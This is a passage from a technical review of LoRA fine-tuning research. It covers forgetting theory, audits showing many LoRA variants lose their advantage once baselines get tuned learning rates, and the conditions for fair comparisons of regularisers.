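The third result has no equivalent for penalties of λ′ or more. On the new task, averaging therefore makes up for a penalty that was too weak. Hao and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 10,000 weights and a penalty of 10⁻⁷, chosen to imitate poor tuning. Averaging gave the lowest error on the new task. In another simulation, they used the best penalty for the new task, 10⁻⁴, and averaging still gave a better trade-off between the tasks.

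Penalties and averaging can differ because a penalty shrinks the change less in directions that the data supports more strongly, while averaging shrinks it by the same proportion in every direction. For example, if the data has a strength of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, a penalty of 1 keeps 90% of the change in the first direction and 50% in the second. The theorem doesn't compare averaging with penalties above 2λ′, so it cannot show that averaging gives the best possible trade-off.

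Hao and colleagues connect their theory to neural networks by treating a network as linear in its weights near the starting point. This is reasonable only if fine-tuning changes the weights very little, and the benchmark drops that most need explaining may come from larger changes.

Hao and colleagues also ran one test with LoRA, on Llama-3-8B and Dolly at rank 32. Averaging raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 but barely changed the MMLU score, which rose from 65.29% to 65.31%, or about three questions. If LoRA had caused a substantial loss on MMLU, the theory would predict a clearer recovery. They don't give the base model's score in this comparison, so there may have been little loss to recover.

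### Proofs about forgetting with low-rank updates

Three other analyses connect forgetting to the low-rank form of the adapter. The linear analysis in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) shows that full fine-tuning can fit a new task perfectly but forget the base task, while LoRA can fit the new task without forgetting the base task. This requires the new task to need only a low-rank change and the base task to depend on many directions. The analysis uses the expected loss over each whole task, so there is no finite training set to memorise, and any forgetting comes from the update itself.

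*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) relates forgetting to the angle between the directions that two tasks use. In the two-weight example, the test input (0, 1) is at 45 degrees to the training input (1, 1), and its answer changed. An input of (1, −1) is at a right angle to the training input, and its answer would be 0 before and after fine-tuning.

The paper also concludes that forgetting can be nearly independent of rank, but only by assuming that the adapter's gradients effectively use about one direction at any rank. It presents this assumption as an observation from experiments. Rank still made some difference on real benchmarks, where the standard deviation of forgetting across ranks was 10% to 19% of the mean.

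Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, derive exact formulas for a linear classifier with a penalty of (λ/2)(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²), which is close to ordinary weight decay. If the new data has k classes with n examples each, the best adapter is zero when λ is at least 1/(k√n). For four classes with 100 examples each, this threshold is 0.025. Below the threshold, the adapter grows as λ decreases, which improves the fit to the new data and increases forgetting.

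Xu and colleagues measure forgetting as a fall in normalised margin rather than in benchmark accuracy. A classifier's margin is the smallest lead that the correct class has over any other class, and they normalise it by dividing by the overall size of the weights. Their main theorems also assume that every new input is perpendicular to every old one. The adapter's output is then exactly zero on all the old examples, so the model classifies them as before. The normalised margin falls only because the adapter makes the weights larger. If the adapter is half the size of the base weights, the normalised margin falls by about 11%, but accuracy on the old examples does not fall. An appendix extends the formulas to inputs that overlap slightly, but Alpaca prompts and MMLU questions may overlap much more, since both are English text that passes through the same layers.

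## Re-tests of adapter methods with tuned learning rates

Most evidence for a new adapter method comes from its inventors, who compare it with ordinary LoRA. If they choose a learning rate that suits only one of the two, the comparison can mislead. In 2026, two groups re-tested many published LoRA variants and searched for the best learning rate for each.

### How often researchers tuned the baseline

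Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers that compared a LoRA variant with ordinary LoRA on text-generating models. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if the authors had run ordinary LoRA at three or more rates. Forty-six papers failed this test. Only one paper, on a method called FourierFT, varied the learning rate, batch size and rank of ordinary LoRA.

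Two methods can also receive updates of different strengths when their nominal learning rates match. The MiLoRA paper used α = 2r for ordinary LoRA but α = r for its own method. Since α acts much like the learning rate, this gave the LoRA baseline a stronger update.

The audit shows how common the problem is, but its 64 papers do not include LoRA Dropout, HiddenKey or BiLoRA, so it does not establish that the problem affected those three.

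### Ten methods at their best rates

Lee and colleagues then tested ordinary LoRA and nine variants on base models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The training data covered mathematics, programming, common sense and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, mostly between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They ran all ten methods on two combinations of model and task, and smaller sets of methods on the rest.

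The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests for Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128. DoRA trains the length and direction of the weight columns separately.

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.48% | 36.84% | 33.62% | 38.13% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.37% | 48.09% | 49.08% | 49.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.60% | 49.33% | 48.22% | 43.84% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 40.76% | 40.24% | 38.70% | 27.18% |
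| Best of 13 rates | 49.60% | 49.45% | 49.17% | 49.43% |

At the lowest learning rate, PiSSA scores almost 17 points higher than LoRA, but at 2 × 10⁻⁴ it scores almost 6 points lower. When each method uses its best learning rate, the two differ by 0.17 points, and the best scores of all ten methods are within 0.84 points of each other.

The gaps on larger models were also small: 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B on mathematics and 1.75 on programming, and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics. The Llama figures come from single runs. When Lee and colleagues varied Gemma's rank, the largest gap was 2.15 points, on programming at rank 4.

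Batch size mattered much less than the learning rate. With PiSSA on Gemma, the best of three batch sizes gave 16.1% on mathematics at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while tuning the rate gave about 20.6% with all three.

### Why methods need different rates

Lee and colleagues explain the different best rates by the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight θ as ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η changes the weight to

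θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

The best learning rate for a direction with curvature λ is 1/λ, and any rate above 2/λ makes training diverge. If λ is 10, a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step. A rate of 0.15 overshoots but still halves the distance to the minimum at each step, while a rate of 0.3 doubles that distance, so training diverges. A network has many directions, and the largest curvature among them limits the learning rate.

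The adapter's starting values affect this curvature. In the smallest adapter, A and B are single numbers, a and b, and the model depends on their product. A small change in b changes the product by a times that amount, so the curvature along b is proportional to a². Starting with a = 3 instead of a = 1 makes this curvature nine times as large and the best learning rate one ninth as large. PiSSA starts from the base matrix's largest components, which give the adapter large initial values.

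At the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's largest curvature was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. MiLoRA's curvature was about twice LoRA's, and its best rate was 3.2 times lower. For LoRA-GA, which starts the adapter from gradients on sample training data, the curvature was up to 100 times LoRA's, but the best rate was only 18 times lower. Curvature is a rough guide to the best rate. The simple formula relating the two describes plain gradient descent, whereas these experiments used a version of Adam.

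The same argument applies to regularisers. A squared penalty adds curvature in every direction, so the best learning rate for LoRA may differ with and without the penalty.

### Variants that restrain the update

In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), He, Ye and colleagues compared 20 variants and reached a similar conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and ordinary LoRA 52.82%. With tuned rates, the best variant scored 75.59% and ordinary LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one test question. Each result comes from one random seed.

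Neither study tested LoRA Dropout, BiLoRA, Flat-LoRA or LaLoRA. Lee et al. used no dropout or weight decay in any run. He et al. found that varying ordinary adapter dropout made little difference to most methods' GSM8K scores, although LoRA-GA's score fell from 72.02% to 51.33%.

However, some variants restrain the update. AdaLoRA adds a penalty, and HiRA multiplies each entry of the update by the matching base weight, which weakens the gradients. The table gives average scores for RoBERTa-base on nine GLUE tasks.

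| Learning rate | LoRA | AdaLoRA | HiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 69.76 | 55.46 | 53.19 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 79.66 | 72.46 | 65.67 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 68.65 | 78.29 | 77.27 |
| 10⁻³ | 43.60 | 79.75 | 79.57 |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 34.18 | 42.99 | 56.98 |

LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ does as well as AdaLoRA at 10⁻³, although AdaLoRA scores 36 points higher when both use 10⁻³. AdaLoRA's restraint therefore mainly raises the best learning rate.

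He and colleagues' scores on individual tasks are also relevant to the one-point GLUE gains that Lin and colleagues reported for AdaLoRA and LoRA Dropout. On the eight tasks that Lin and colleagues used, AdaLoRA at its best single learning rate averages 84.6 in He and colleagues' results, against 83.6 for LoRA. When the rate is tuned separately for each task, LoRA averages 85.1 and AdaLoRA 84.7. The two studies used different models, and a 0.4-point difference from one seed means little. Still, tuning can remove an advantage as large as LoRA Dropout's on GLUE.

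Overfitting had little chance to affect the results of these re-tests. Lee and colleagues mostly trained for a single epoch on large datasets. On GLUE, He and colleagues trained for ten epochs but reported the best epoch's test score, so preventing a decline in later epochs would not raise a method's score.

Both studies also mainly measured what the models learned. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Alpaca and tested it only on IFEval, where LoRA's best score was 28.20% and DoRA's was 27.42%, a difference of about four prompts. They give no score for the base model, so even this test cannot show a loss. They acknowledge that some variants may still be better at preventing forgetting.

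### How an untuned baseline makes a regulariser look effective

The invented figures below describe a regulariser that does nothing except halve the adapter's update.

| Learning rate | Regulariser | Relative size of update | New task | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | No | 4 | 60% | 54% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | No | 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | 1 | 62% | 59% |
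| 10⁻⁴ | No | 1 | 62% | 59% |

A researcher who tests only the highest learning rate will find that the regulariser adds four points on both the new task and MMLU. Halving the learning rate adds the same four points, because anything that shrinks the update helps when the rate is too high. A regulariser is worth using only if it reaches a combination of scores that ordinary LoRA cannot reach at any learning rate, such as 64% on the new task and 59% on MMLU.

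Joshi and colleagues found a case of this problem in research on forgetting. Chen and colleagues had compared ordinary full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. They trained models on MMLU and measured general ability with five other tests. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reinforcement learning gained 12.0 points on MMLU and lost 1.2 in general ability, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 9.3 and lost 33.0. After they cut the learning rate for fine-tuning to a fifth and used smaller batches, fine-tuning gained 12.1 points on MMLU and 0.6 in general ability.

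When the new task was instruction following, tuning the learning rate reduced the loss caused by ordinary fine-tuning from 25.9 points to 1.6, but reinforcement learning still gained 3.2 points more on the task than fine-tuning did.

A learning rate that was too high probably doesn't explain LoRA Dropout's 1.86-point lead on MMLU, because Lin and colleagues' peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is low for LoRA. But they give MMLU results for only that rate, so ordinary LoRA might do better at another.

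### Baselines tuned only for the new task

Tuning every method is not enough if researchers choose the settings only by accuracy on the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each author. They tuned each method's settings and reported the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new facts.

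| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: change in MMLU | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | 83.3% | −3.6 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | 69.5% | +0.9 |
| Penalty on distance from base weights | 83.5% | −14.3 | 82.8% | −3.9 |
| Averaging with base weights | 82.5% | −7.2 | 80.8% | −7.0 |
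| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | 82.0% | −3.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | 84.3% | −2.6 |

FINCH, their own method, sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the recent training loss, up to a maximum, so the rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1. FINCH's advantage is large on Qwen and much smaller on Llama.

The selection rule may have rejected better settings for the other methods. It would have chosen a run with 83% on the new facts and a large MMLU loss over one with 82% and hardly any loss. This may partly explain the poor MMLU scores after weight averaging, since the rule favours versions that keep most of the update.

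With the small learning rate, by contrast, the models kept their MMLU accuracy but learned far less. Longer training might have helped. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small models learned English and then trained on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Models trained with lower learning rates had forgotten less at that point but needed more steps to reach it.

### What a fair trial must hold equal

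Both methods in a comparison need the same number of tuning trials, because trying more settings raises the best score even if none is better. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of four equally good settings will average about 0.5 points above their true accuracy, and the best of sixteen about 0.9. If a researcher tries three strengths of a regulariser at each of four learning rates, ordinary LoRA should also get twelve trials. The questions used to choose the settings must be different from those used for the final scores. Joshi and colleagues set aside 503 MMLU questions for choosing settings and reported results on the other 13,539.

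A full search can take a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then trying lower rates if general accuracy has fallen by more than two points and higher rates otherwise. This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the same settings as the full search on two tasks, and on the third its settings scored 2.7 points lower in combined learning and retention.

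The trial must also hold accuracy on the trained task equal, because a model that learns less usually forgets less. One way is to compare the best MMLU scores among runs that reach a chosen accuracy on the trained task. Joshi and colleagues also do the reverse, setting a maximum loss of general accuracy and comparing how much each method learns. The result can depend on the limit chosen. On the bar exam data, raising it from two points to three increased self-distillation's lead over ordinary fine-tuning from 1.3 points to 11.2. Reporting the whole range of results avoids dependence on one limit.

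Each method needs several seeds. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics runs on Gemma, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.8 points for both LoRA and PiSSA at their best rates with a batch size of 64. With three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is

0.8 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.65 points,

so an advantage of less than about 1.3 points could easily be chance. Detecting half a point at two standard errors would take about 20 seeds per method. Seed variation on MMLU may be smaller, and a pilot run with a few seeds would give a better estimate.

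Both methods must also use the same prompt format. Testing them zero-shot and five-shot would help show whether a regulariser has preserved knowledge or only the model's old way of answering. For tests with written answers, Joshi and colleagues suggest adding multiple-choice versions, which could show whether a model has lost the knowledge or only the ability to express it.
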